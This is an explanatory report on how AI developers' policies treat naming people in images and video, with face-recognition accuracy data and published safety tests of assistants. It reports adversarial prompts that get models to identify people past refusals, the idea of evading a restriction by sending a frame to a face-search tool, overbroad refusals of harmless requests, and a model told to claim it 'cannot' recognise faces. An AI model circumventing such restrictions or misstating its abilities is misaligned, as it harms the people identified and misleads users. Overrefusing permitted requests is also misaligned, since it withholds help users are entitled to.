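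Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should provide information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In OpenAI's example, the assistant should give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. By the same test, an assistant could name the mayor in footage of a speech but should hesitate to name her in footage of her leaving a clinic. The test is awkward to apply to an unnamed face, because the assistant has to recognise the person before it can tell whether they are a public figure. OpenAI took a stricter line with GPT-4V, an early model that could read images. According to the model's 2023 system card, OpenAI trained it to refuse to identify people in photographs, including celebrities.

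The privacy section of OpenAI's document leaves readers to work out whether a bystander's name counts as private. Its three worked examples all concern contact details for a mayor, some estate agents and a company's staff. None includes an image or video, though OpenAI uses video examples elsewhere in the document, such as an assistant that warns a user about unstable scaffolding overhead. A name alone often isn't private, but it might be when it identifies who was at a particular doorstep at 9:40 p.m.

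An exception allows the assistant to transform or analyse material the user has supplied, even when the output would otherwise be restricted. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and the assistant correctly returns a spreadsheet of names, class years and telephone numbers. The assistant may use only what is in the user's material and may not fill in missing parts. It should also assume that the user had the right to share the file. For the doorbell clip, this would let the assistant transcribe "It's Dan" or copy the lettering on the visitor's jacket. The exception would not cover a surname recalled from training or found by a web search, because that would be new material. It is less clear whether the exception covers verification. If the householder supplies a labelled photograph of his brother, both pictures are his own, but neither contains the confirmation that the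 visitor is his brother.

In the Model Spec's section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI says that when a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, the assistant should typically assume good intentions and comply. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the same principle governs privacy requests, the assistant should not decide whether to name someone by asking "Why do you want to know?" This is sensible because a stalker can easily claim to be a worried relative. The assistant may still ask what the user needs. In OpenAI's model answer to the request for the mayor's personal number, the assistant refuses, then invites the user to explain why they want to make contact so that it can suggest an official channel.

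The rules are harder to apply in an emergency. OpenAI gives root authority to both the privacy rule and a rule on preventing imminent harm, and tells the model to default to inaction when root principles conflict. Suppose the visitor collapses on the step and the householder asks who he is in order to call his family. If the assistant regards the name as private, the default favours withholding it, but the assistant can still tell the householder to call an ambulance.

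OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* has since introduced a revised version dated 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the levels of authority essentially unchanged from the previous version. The new version's explanation of the purpose of root rules puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" and less on physical harm, a change he considers bad.

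Mowshowitz also reports a new instruction not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An assistant that is not allowed to name a person from their face, for instance, should not send the frame to a face-search tool and repeat the result. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The 2025 privacy examples have the same weakness. For example, it is obvious that an assistant should not hand over an employee's credit card details.

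### Anthropic and Amazon refuse every name

Anthropic and Amazon have a simpler rule for their general models. In a list of Claude's limitations, Anthropic writes that the model "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The statement includes no exception for celebrities, people who have consented or operators who can vouch for them.

Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy for this rule, but the version of the policy that took effect in September 2025 is narrower. It prohibits tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and lists face recognition as one means of doing so. It also prohibits obtaining biometric data without permission. A user who asks which actor appears in a still from a film is doing neither, but the vision guide has Claude refuse. The policy also bans systems that infer emotions, except for medical or safety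 reasons. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this one is not limited to workplaces and schools. The policy also bans biometric categorisation by race, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

When Anthropic announced that version, it said it would continue to support back-office and analytical work for police while restricting surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. Summarising a bodycam recording could therefore be acceptable, but following one bystander through a week of recordings probably would not be. Anthropic's guidance on agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, applies the same usage policy to them. The ban on tracking therefore covers an agent that searches the web to work out a stranger's movements, even if it never examines a face.

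Anthropic has been more specific about relatives and friends. In 2024 it published the standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which told the model to respond "as if it is completely face blind". If a user said who was in the picture, Claude could discuss that person, but it could not confirm that the face matched the name. For example, it could answer a user who wrote "This is my brother Dan, what is he carrying?" but could not confirm Dan's identity for one who asked "Is this my brother Dan?"

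According to Amazon's documentation, its Nova models do not identify or name people in images, documents or videos and will refuse requests to do so. Amazon does sell face recognition in other products. Its Rekognition service searches face galleries and recognises celebrities, and Ring's doorbells recognise saved visitors. Since 2020, Amazon has barred police from using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. Amazon therefore limits identification to products built for it, where a customer must choose a gallery and accept specific terms.

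A blanket refusal is easy to understand and test, and it doesn't require the model to judge who is famous. But it also makes the assistant refuse harmless requests, such as naming a president in a news photograph.

### Microsoft's police terms and the general policies of Google and xAI

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure OpenAI, under its own terms. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* describes a May 2024 revision of those terms. An earlier version had prohibited every user from identifying or verifying people from media containing faces. The revised terms ban American police from using the service for any face recognition. They ban police everywhere from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, including body-worn and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The terms also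 prohibit emotion recognition.

TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* suggests that this wording leaves police outside the United States free to use fixed cameras and to search recordings at the station. The article calls that speculation, and Microsoft declined to explain the change. If that reading is right, the gap is large, because police usually give an assistant footage they have already recorded. TechRadar also notes that Axon, which supplies police technology, had announced it would use GPT-4 to help transcribe bodycam audio for police reports. A transcript can contain the name of everyone who speaks or is spoken to, and face-recognition rules don't apply to it.

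Google's general policy for generative AI, last revised in December 2024, prohibits using biometrics without legally required consent. The rule therefore depends on local law and is stricter in Illinois than in a state without a biometric statute. The policy also prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent, wherever they are. Read literally, that clause would cover a householder who asks for every clip of a visitor, yet Google's own home cameras offer this search for saved faces. In Google Photos, Gemini answers questions about a photo library using the names that the user has given to groups of faces, according to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*. Google seems to accept identification within a collection that the user has labelled, at least in products designed for it.

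xAI, the developer of Grok, has the least specific rules. Its January 2025 acceptable use policy forbids users to violate a person's privacy or right of publicity, without a separate rule on recognising faces.

All these policies depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Alibaba released the Qwen3-VL models for anyone to download under the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no restrictions on identifying people. People can run such a model on a home computer without an account, so the developer can't stop misuse by closing one.

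### Google's camera glasses

For its new glasses, due on sale on 10 December 2026, Google has built part of its rule into the image processing. Izadi (2026) announced the design on 12 November in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*. When the wearer asks Gemini about a scene, software is meant to redact bystanders' faces before the model processes the picture. The model can't recall or match a face it never receives, so this protection does not depend on Gemini refusing the request.

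The redaction applies only to questions put to Gemini. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* reports that it does not cover photos and videos the wearer saves. A wearer could record a stranger, save the clip and upload it to another assistant with the face intact. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, stresses that the redaction is how the system is intended to work and advises organisations to test it before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

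Redaction also leaves the rest of the scene visible, and the models that Bao and colleagues tested could often name a public figure from that alone. A badge or a house number could still identify a private person. Redaction also makes Gemini less useful to wearers, because it cannot describe an expression that the software has removed.

Google's other rules for the glasses apply to wearers and app makers. According to Pogorelec, wearers must agree not to record people without permission or film in sensitive places, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who does. Google's app store bans apps that use the camera for real-time facial identification. That wording could still allow an app that runs a face search on a saved photograph a minute later.

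Google's position on face recognition in glasses has hardened. In 2013 it told developers for Google Glass, its first camera eyewear, that it would not add the feature without strong privacy protections (Chapman, 2013, *Google nixes face-recognition features in Glass eyewear*). After reports that Meta was developing face recognition for its own glasses, Izadi, who leads Google's new glasses, told CNN that Google has no plans to add it now or in the future. The new statement sets no conditions, but Google could still change its plans.

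### Four people, six developers

The table compares the rules for four people a user might ask about. It covers the October 2025 Model Spec, Microsoft's 2024 terms and the current or dated policies described above. "Relative" means a person whose name the user has already supplied.

| | Celebrity | Stranger | Relative | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public, low-risk information allowed; Model Spec has no example with a face | Private or sensitive information refused; a name depends on context | User's own label can be repeated; no clear rule on confirming a match | Police use needs approval; real-time identification in public banned |
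| Anthropic | Refuses to name | Refuses to name | Refuses to name; 2024 instructions allowed discussion under the user's label | Refuses to name; tracking without consent banned |
| Amazon Nova | Refuses to name | Refuses to name | Refuses to identify | Refuses to name |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Outside the police terms | Outside the police terms | Outside the police terms | Face recognition banned for US police; real-time use on mobile cameras banned for all police |
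| Google | No specific rule on naming; glasses redact faces | Legally required consent for biometrics; tracking without consent banned; glasses redact faces | Home cameras and Photos use saved names; glasses redact faces | No separate rule for suspects in the general policy |
| xAI | General privacy rule only | General privacy rule only | General privacy rule only | General privacy rule only |

The rules are clearest when the developer refuses everyone or the customer is a police force, and least clear when a private user asks about a stranger or a relative, even though home cameras and phones lead to many such requests.

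### Rules built for institutions

Terms such as "database", "remote biometric identification" and "workplace" describe what companies and governments do. A man can film a woman in a café and later ask for her name without being involved in any of that. He can do serious harm with the answer, but a policy written for surveillance systems may cover his request only in a general sentence about privacy.

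Approval for police use has a similar weakness. OpenAI can review a police department's project, but an officer might use a personal account, and a shop's security guard or a private investigator might make the same request without clearly counting as law enforcement. Unless the operator supplies more information, the model has only a clip and a question, which don't show whether anyone has approved the work.

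There is a reasonable case for keeping these rules general. A policy that tried to list every private use would be long and soon out of date, and account monitoring can reveal patterns that a single conversation does not. These reasons are stronger for repeated abuse than for a single request, because naming someone even once may lead to harm.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

Anthropic lists Claude's refusal to name people alongside its difficulties with counting small objects and judging positions. The sentence uses both "cannot", which describes an inability, and "refuses", which describes a decision. A user could reasonably conclude that Claude is unable to recognise anyone, when Anthropic has decided that it should not name them. Anthropic went further in 2024, when it instructed Claude to act "face blind", as though it lacked the ability.

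One argument for saying "can't" is that an open refusal can itself reveal something. If an assistant says "I don't recognise him" about most people and "I won't name her" about a few, the second answer suggests that the woman is well known. "Can't" is also ordinary English for "not allowed to", and OpenAI uses it that way in its model refusals. But if the assistant answers "I don't name people from their faces" about everyone, it tells the user that the limit is a policy without revealing anything about the person in the picture.

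A householder who thinks the model can't identify people may buy a stronger tool, while one who understands that a policy prevents it may ask for a description or take the clip to the police. OpenAI's specification addresses the general issue, and the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### Names that do not come from a face

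Most of the specific restrictions concern faces or biometric data, so they don't cover identifying people from context. Microsoft's police terms and Google's redaction would not stop a model from reading a badge. OpenAI's ban on real-time biometric identification does not cover identifying someone by combining a uniform, a street sign and a web search, though its general privacy rules might.

Anthropic's and Amazon's rules against naming people, by contrast, are too broad because they don't specify whether the source of the name matters. Taken literally, they would stop an assistant from reading the name on a footballer's shirt or repeating the caption under a news photograph, even though the user can already see that text.

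OpenAI has set a clearer rule for voices. According to its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak, the company trained the model to refuse to identify speakers by voice but to recognise famous quotations. For example, it should name Abraham Lincoln as the source if someone recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to name a celebrity who reads out a random sentence.

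A similar rule for video would let an assistant report "It's Dan" from the doorbell recording while declining to name the visitor from his face. It would not settle whether the assistant should combine "Dan" with the company name on his van to search for his surname. The householder already has both clues, but the search could reveal the visitor's full name and perhaps his home address.

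## How accurately people and traits can be read from video

Developers deciding whether an assistant may name people need to know how often the name would be right. On good photographs, the best dedicated face-recognition software almost never misses a person who is in its gallery. It makes more errors on footage, and it can return someone else's name when the person filmed is not in the gallery. Most traits are harder to judge than identity because the video often doesn't show enough to judge them.

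### Faces in good photographs

The main public measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs developers' algorithms on photographs the developers have not seen. An algorithm makes a *false match* when it links two different people, and a *miss* when it fails to link two images of one person. The system's owner sets the threshold for a match, and raising it reduces false matches but increases misses. A miss rate therefore means little without the *false match rate*, the share of comparisons between different people that result in a match.

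Even algorithms well below the top of NIST's ranking are good at one-to-one verification. Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 entries in March 2026, yet it missed only 1.08% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person, at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

One-to-many search is harder, because the algorithm has to give a low score to everyone in the gallery except the right person. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's largest search test, which uses a gallery of mugshots of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since 2025, but the announcement gives no absolute error rates. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks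 in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that the best algorithm on the 12-million gallery in March 2025, from the Japanese company NEC, had an error rate of 0.07%.

These results are for recent software, and a police force or shop may still use older software. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's work, Grother (2026) compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

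### From photographs to footage

Face recognition works within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable angle, light, sharpness, resolution and compression. Footage often falls outside it. The best evidence on how much this matters is *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, in which Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) searched galleries for people filmed on the move and compared the best results of 2024 with the best of 2015.

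| Scene | People in gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers allowed a different number of false alarms in each scene, from one at the boarding gate to 200 in the arena. Still, the progress is large. The weakest result, from the journalism clips, is probably the most relevant to personal video. The celebrities in those clips often face away from the camera, and the gallery photographs are informal too, so the task is much like searching for someone in a phone clip among pictures from social media.

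Most algorithms used to fail on side views. In 2020 the algorithm from the vendor Paravision, which led NIST's side-view test, still missed 39% of people when set to allow one false alarm per thousand searches (Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment*). Grother has since put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million and used ten algorithms to search it with other photographs of himself. They returned the portrait first, with a high score, even for a photograph in full profile. A test on one man doesn't establish an error rate, and a few of his other pictures still produced weak matches or none.

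Hom and colleagues found that algorithms could recognise cooperative people at 300 metres, even through air made turbulent by heat. Accuracy fell sharply from 650 metres. The cameras had long lenses, which most doorbells and phones lack. Blur and compression also cause errors, but the video results don't separate the effect of either from the effects of other flaws in the footage.

Poor footage can do harm because a blurred or distant face may match the wrong person. Grother reports that both false matches and misses become more common as a face turns away from the camera. He also shows a 32 by 24 pixel image that scores high against a photograph of a different person. The doorbell visitor's face, at about 56 pixels across, is not much larger, so a search could return a wrong name with a high score.

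Ageing mainly causes missed matches, and the effect is worst for people who were young in the gallery photograph. In a gallery of 1.6 million people, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had been photographed ten years earlier as young teenagers. It was most accurate for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60, and Grother notes that some other algorithms do much better. Identifying a long-missing child, often the most sympathetic use of face recognition, is therefore also one of the more difficult.

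### Who gets falsely matched

False match rates differ greatly between groups. For a 2023 Innovatrics algorithm, Grother reports rates at the same threshold of about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 between Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. An operator who relied on the overall rate of 3 in 100,000 would underestimate the risk of a false match between Nigerian women over 65 by a factor of more than 400.

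Searches show similar gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes an algorithm that raised false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, and for West African women about 19 times as often. Part of this difference comes from the makeup of the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A person is more likely to be falsely matched when the gallery contains more people from their own group. If most false matches occur within a group, dividing by group size changes the ratios to about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women, so the algorithm appears to serve the two groups about equally badly.

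False matches and misses have different causes. Misses depend heavily on photo quality, including how well dark skin is exposed, so better cameras can reduce them. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false match rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, possibly because some groups were scarce in the training data. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. The gaps therefore depend on the algorithm and are not a fixed property of anyone's face, so an operator has to check them for the algorithm it uses.

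### One search of a million faces

Even a very low error rate can produce mostly wrong answers when the gallery is large. If an operator searches a gallery of 1,000,000 faces with a false match rate of one in a million, the system compares the target with about a million wrong people, so the expected number of false candidates is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1.

If the person in the footage is in the gallery half the time, and the system finds them in 90% of those cases, an average search returns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 correct candidates. Adding the one false candidate expected per search gives 1.45 candidates, so only 31% of the names (0.45 / 1.45) would be right, and the rest would belong to the wrong people.

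An assistant that reports only the highest-scoring name would do better. Grother gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the size of the gallery. Here that is 63%. If the right person always scores highest when the system finds them, a wrong name can come first only in the 55% of searches that miss the right person. It does so in 63% of those, or about 35% of all searches. A reported name is therefore right 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 56% of the time.

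The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations on the first calculation show.

| Change | Correct candidates | False candidates | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 1 | 31% |
| Person is in the gallery one time in twenty | 0.045 | 1 | 4% |
| False match rate is ten times higher for the person's group | 0.45 | 10 | 4% |
| Stricter threshold: one false match in 100 million, 80% found | 0.40 | 0.01 | 98% |
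| Household gallery of 50, false match rate of one in a thousand | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |

Face search can be useful because, as the fourth row shows, the best algorithms can run at very strict thresholds and still find most people if the image is good. The formula also doesn't fit every algorithm, since some keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. But police often search with no threshold, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to review, and all of them are wrong if the police have never photographed the man in the footage.

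### People who check the machine

Human review is the usual safeguard against a false candidate, but reviewers often make mistakes. White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of eight faces that passport software had picked as possible matches. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

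Specialists compare faces accurately when they have time. Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked examiners, students and others to judge 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Each score was the chance of rating a same-person pair as more likely to match than a different-person pair, so guessing earns 0.5. The median forensic examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68 and the best algorithm 0.96. Individual scores varied widely within every group. Combining one examiner's ratings with the algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings.

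That benefit depended on the examiner and the algorithm judging the pair separately, but a detective or a householder normally sees the algorithm's answer first. Howard and colleagues (2020) found that telling volunteers a computer's result for two faces shifted their judgement towards that result. The software also selects candidates who resemble the probe image, so the wrong candidates are harder to tell apart from the right person than random strangers would be.

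People have an advantage over software with faces they know. Grother lists friends and relatives, twins and siblings among the cases where a human may outperform the software. Someone who wants to know whether a visitor is his brother may do best to watch the clip himself.

### What general models score

The open general-purpose multimodal models that researchers have tested are much worse at matching faces than dedicated software. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested nine of them on whether images showed the same person. It reports each model's *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. Guessing would give 50%. On IJB-C, which has several images of each person, the rate was 10.43% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 33.69% for the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B. On RFW, which was built to compare accuracy across racial groups, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's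 rate rose to about 35%.

The researchers attribute much of that difference to averaging, since IJB-C lets a model combine scores from many images. A video also supplies many images, so a model that compared several frames might come closer to the better figure. Even 10% would be a poor basis for a search. The Iris ID algorithm missed about 1% of true pairs while making one false match in a million. Only four of the nine general models gave scores fine enough to set a threshold at one false match in a thousand.

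Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) reached the same conclusion on RFW and five other test sets in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, as did Li and Shi when they compared a general model with a face encoder. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and their scores are not an upper limit for the largest commercial assistants. An assistant connected to a face-search tool would be as accurate as the tool, whatever its own ability.

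### Clothes, bodies and gait

Software that follows a person between cameras often relies on clothing, which works only until the person changes clothes. In the standard test, the software ranks stored images by their similarity to a picture of one pedestrian, and the score is how often the right person comes first. Leading systems score above 95% on Market-1501, a widely used set of images from six cameras on a university campus, but each person in it wears the same clothes throughout.

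Gu and colleagues (2022) tested how a change of clothes affects a method designed to ignore clothing. On one dataset, it ranked the right person first in 100% of searches when clothes stayed the same and in 55% when they changed. Software could probably link two of the householder's clips of the dark-coated visitor from the same evening. A match with a clip from the following week would be much less certain, and somebody else in a similar coat might rank first.

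Laboratory results overstate how reliably software can identify people by their gait, which should stay recognizable when they change clothes. Fan and colleagues (2023) built a gait system that ranked the right person first 97.6% of the time when people walked normally in a laboratory. That fell to 77.4% when they wore coats, and to 64.6% on supermarket footage, where people stop, turn and disappear behind shelves. Newer systems have improved on the supermarket result.

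Some recent systems combine face, body and gait to identify people. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) describes tests of five such systems on short videos filmed from up to 500 metres away. NIST's video evaluation left out body, gait and clothing, so buyers of these systems have no public ranking comparable to the one for faces.

### Apparent age and emotion

Researchers can check a face match against the person's actual identity. They often have no such check for inferred traits, and sometimes the labels they train the software on are themselves guesses.

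Age is the easiest trait to estimate, because everyone has a date of birth and faces change with time. In NIST's 2024 evaluation, the best algorithm was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on visa photographs, compared with 4.3 years for the best in 2014. Shops that check the identity of anyone who looks under 25 need to know whether a minor could pass as older than that. The lowest error rate on that test in May 2026 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Lighting, make-up, illness and a hard life all affect apparent age, so it is reasonable to describe the visitor as "about sixty" but not as "61".

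Faces show emotion less reliably than most people assume. A review by Barrett and colleagues (2019) found that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that people feeling an emotion showed the full expression traditionally assigned to it only about 13% of the time.

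The main evidence on the other side comes from Cowen and colleagues (2021), who used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of facial expression occurred in similar situations around the world, so expressions are not random. But the network had learned from human raters' labels, so it measured what expressions looked like to the raters, and the researchers did not ask the people on screen how they felt. An assistant can report that someone is scowling, but it usually needs information from outside the footage to tell whether they are angry.

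### Drunkenness and lying

Video can show some of alcohol's effects, but it doesn't measure alcohol as a breath test does. Keshtkaran and colleagues (2024) filmed 60 volunteers in a driving simulator and sorted them into three levels of intoxication with 75% accuracy. The camera was close, the task was fixed, and the researchers knew that alcohol was the likely cause of any change. Under looser conditions, Langenbucher and Nathan (1983) found that bartenders, police officers and social drinkers judged people's level of intoxication correctly only about a quarter of the time. Fatigue or diabetes can also make a person stumble, and a viewer can't rule them out from a forty-second doorbell clip.

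Whether someone is lying depends on what they believe, which a camera can't record. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether speakers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2015) reported about 75% accuracy for software tested on 121 clips of courtroom testimony, partly using coded facial expressions and gestures. But their labels came largely from trial outcomes, and courts make mistakes. The clips also came from only a few dozen speakers, so a program that learned which speakers tended to lie, or how defendants differ from witnesses, could score well without detecting lies.

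### Sexual orientation and criminality

Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained software on photographs from an American dating site. Given one gay and one straight man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time from a single picture. For women, the figure was 71%. They suggested that some of the signal came from the shape of the face. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) argued that glasses, make-up, facial hair and the angle of a selfie could account for it. Leuner (2019) found that a model could classify men with 63% accuracy and women with 72% from pictures so blurred that little more than colour and brightness remained. That result shows how much a model can learn from the way people present themselves on a dating site, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from facial shape.

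Even the original result is unreliable for judging individuals. Wang and Kosinski simulated a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using at least five pictures of each man. Of the 100 men the software rated most likely to be gay, 47 were. A large face search has the same base-rate problem, but here a mislabeled person has no reliable way to prove the answer wrong.

Criminality is not a facial trait, because a conviction depends on what a person did, what the law prohibited, and whether police and courts acted. Wu and Zhang (2016) nevertheless reported almost 90% accuracy in separating 730 convicted Chinese men from 1,126 others by their identity photographs. Police supplied many of the convicts' photographs, and the rest came from the internet. Critics noticed that the non-criminals more often wore white collars and seemed to be smiling slightly. Bowyer and colleagues (2020) concluded that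 such studies detect differences between collections of photographs. The question "Does he look like a burglar?" therefore has no correct answer, and a better model would not change that.

### From a benchmark to one clip

A benchmark's error rate is an average over many images, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular clip will produce an unreliable match. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match. Better algorithms have probably reduced that share since.

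NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, and that each developer uses its own scale. An assistant that received a score of 0.92 from a tool and told the householder it was "92% sure" would be making up that figure. To estimate the probability, it would need to know how often such scores were right on similar footage, and how likely it was, before the search, that the visitor was in the gallery. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) notes that this prior probability varies by application, so it cannot be taken from a benchmark.

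Forty matching frames from one doorbell are much weaker evidence than forty independent matches. The frames share the same lens, light and angle, so a man who resembles the visitor in the first frame will probably resemble him in most of the others. The product may also differ from the algorithms tested in the laboratory, which NIST (2020) described as prototypes. An operator could estimate the true error rate more closely by testing its own system on labelled clips from its own cameras, with people of the ages and backgrounds who pass them.

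## What tests of AI assistants have found

An assistant may recognise the person in a picture but decline to identify them, or it may guess a name without recognising them. Accuracy figures alone therefore can't predict how an assistant will respond when a householder uploads a doorbell clip and asks who the visitor is. Developers and outside researchers have tested how assistants respond to requests to identify people, but mostly with still photographs, often of celebrities, and usually by counting refusals.

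### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's testing and safeguards, describes how the company tested whether GPT-4 would identify people in photographs before releasing its image features. OpenAI took photographs of celebrities, public servants and politicians, including members of Congress, from research datasets. It used photographs of its employees to represent people it called semi-private and private. GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and OpenAI reported that it had reduced the model's accuracy at identifying people to 0%.

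The second figure is another measure of refusal. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 20%. A model that scored zero had stopped answering, so the result doesn't show how many of the faces it could have named. Employees are a fair substitute for private people in one respect, since the model had probably seen few captioned pictures of them. But if a model fails to refuse when it has never learned a face, it is likely to give a wrong name, and neither score measures how often that happened.

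A separate automatic test covered ungrounded inference, meaning conclusions the image doesn't support, with questions such as "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" about a person in a picture. The model passed by refusing. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped to allow more answers in low-risk situations later. A uniform, for example, can sometimes justify an answer to the question about a person's job. A model that was too cautious about people would have most disadvantaged the blind users who tried GPT-4V in the Be My AI pilot.

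OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares how an early version of GPT-4o and the released version handled voice requests they should refuse and ones they should answer. Correct refusals to identify a speaker by voice rose from 83% to 98%. Correct responses to permitted requests, such as attributing a famous quotation, rose from 70% to 83%. The released model therefore mishandled permitted requests more often (about one in six) than forbidden ones (one in fifty). OpenAI's image tests for identification include no figure for permitted requests, so a model that refused to read out a name badge would not score lower.

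GPT-4o was also tested on questions about a speaker's traits. It was supposed to refuse questions that sound alone could not settle, such as those about intelligence, religion or criminal history, and to give hedged answers about audible traits, such as an accent. Correct behaviour rose from 60% to 84%. Because one score covers both kinds of question, it does not show how much of the remaining 16% was refusing to describe accents, which is an inconvenience, and how much was judging personality from a voice, which could damage someone's reputation.

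By April 2025, OpenAI was reporting results for ordinary prompts separately from those for adversarial prompts, which testers write to get around a refusal. The system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) also includes updated scores for the older o1. Each score is the share of responses that OpenAI counted as correct.

| Test | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person, ordinary prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
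| Identifying a person, adversarial prompts | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary prompts | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial prompts | 82% | 81% | 92% |

Assistants that refuse ordinary requests can still comply when users deliberately pressure them. The newer models mostly resisted this better than o1, but OpenAI published the scores without saying whose photographs it used or how many prompts each percentage is based on. Readers therefore can't tell whether o3 protected strangers as well as it protected celebrities.

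### Where the published figures stop

OpenAI's later flagship system cards report results from different image tests instead. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) uses a set introduced a month earlier with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser. OpenAI used the same set for GPT-5.2 in December. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the set covers hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but not naming people or judging their traits. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) returns to the earlier tests in its section on vision.

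The April 2025 scores are therefore the latest on identification in this series of cards. OpenAI may still run such tests internally, and it also publishes cards for updates and specialised products, such as the one for GPT-Live-1.1 listed on its *Deployment safety* page.

Saturation could explain part of the change, since a test on which every model scores 100% can't show progress. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave that reason for planning to retire an older set of text prompts. But the adversarial scores still had plenty of room for improvement. A change in training may also have made refusal rates less useful to OpenAI. With GPT-5, it began to judge whether the answer itself was safe, whereas earlier training had mostly taught models either to comply or to refuse.

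The gap makes it harder to check whether OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec on public figures. A current score could show whether they now name a mayor in a news photograph and still decline to name the person standing next to her.

### Four pictures and six models

A July 2025 test clearly showed the contrast between developers. A data scientist gave six models four pictures and asked them to name every notable person. The pictures showed Barack Obama on the campaign trail, the data scientist himself, Mark Zuckerberg with his wife Priscilla Chan, and the four leads of a new *Fantastic Four* film in costume.

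| Model | Obama | The tester | Zuckerberg and Chan | Film poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Described the scene | Described him | Declined | Named the film only |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Found nobody notable | Both correct | All four correct |
| Llama 4 Scout | Correct | Found nobody notable | Right names in the wrong order | Actors from an earlier film, with one error |
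| Mistral Small 3.2 | Correct | Said it can't identify people | Zuckerberg correct, Chan wrong | Five wrong names |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Correct | Found nobody notable | Both correct | Characters' names |

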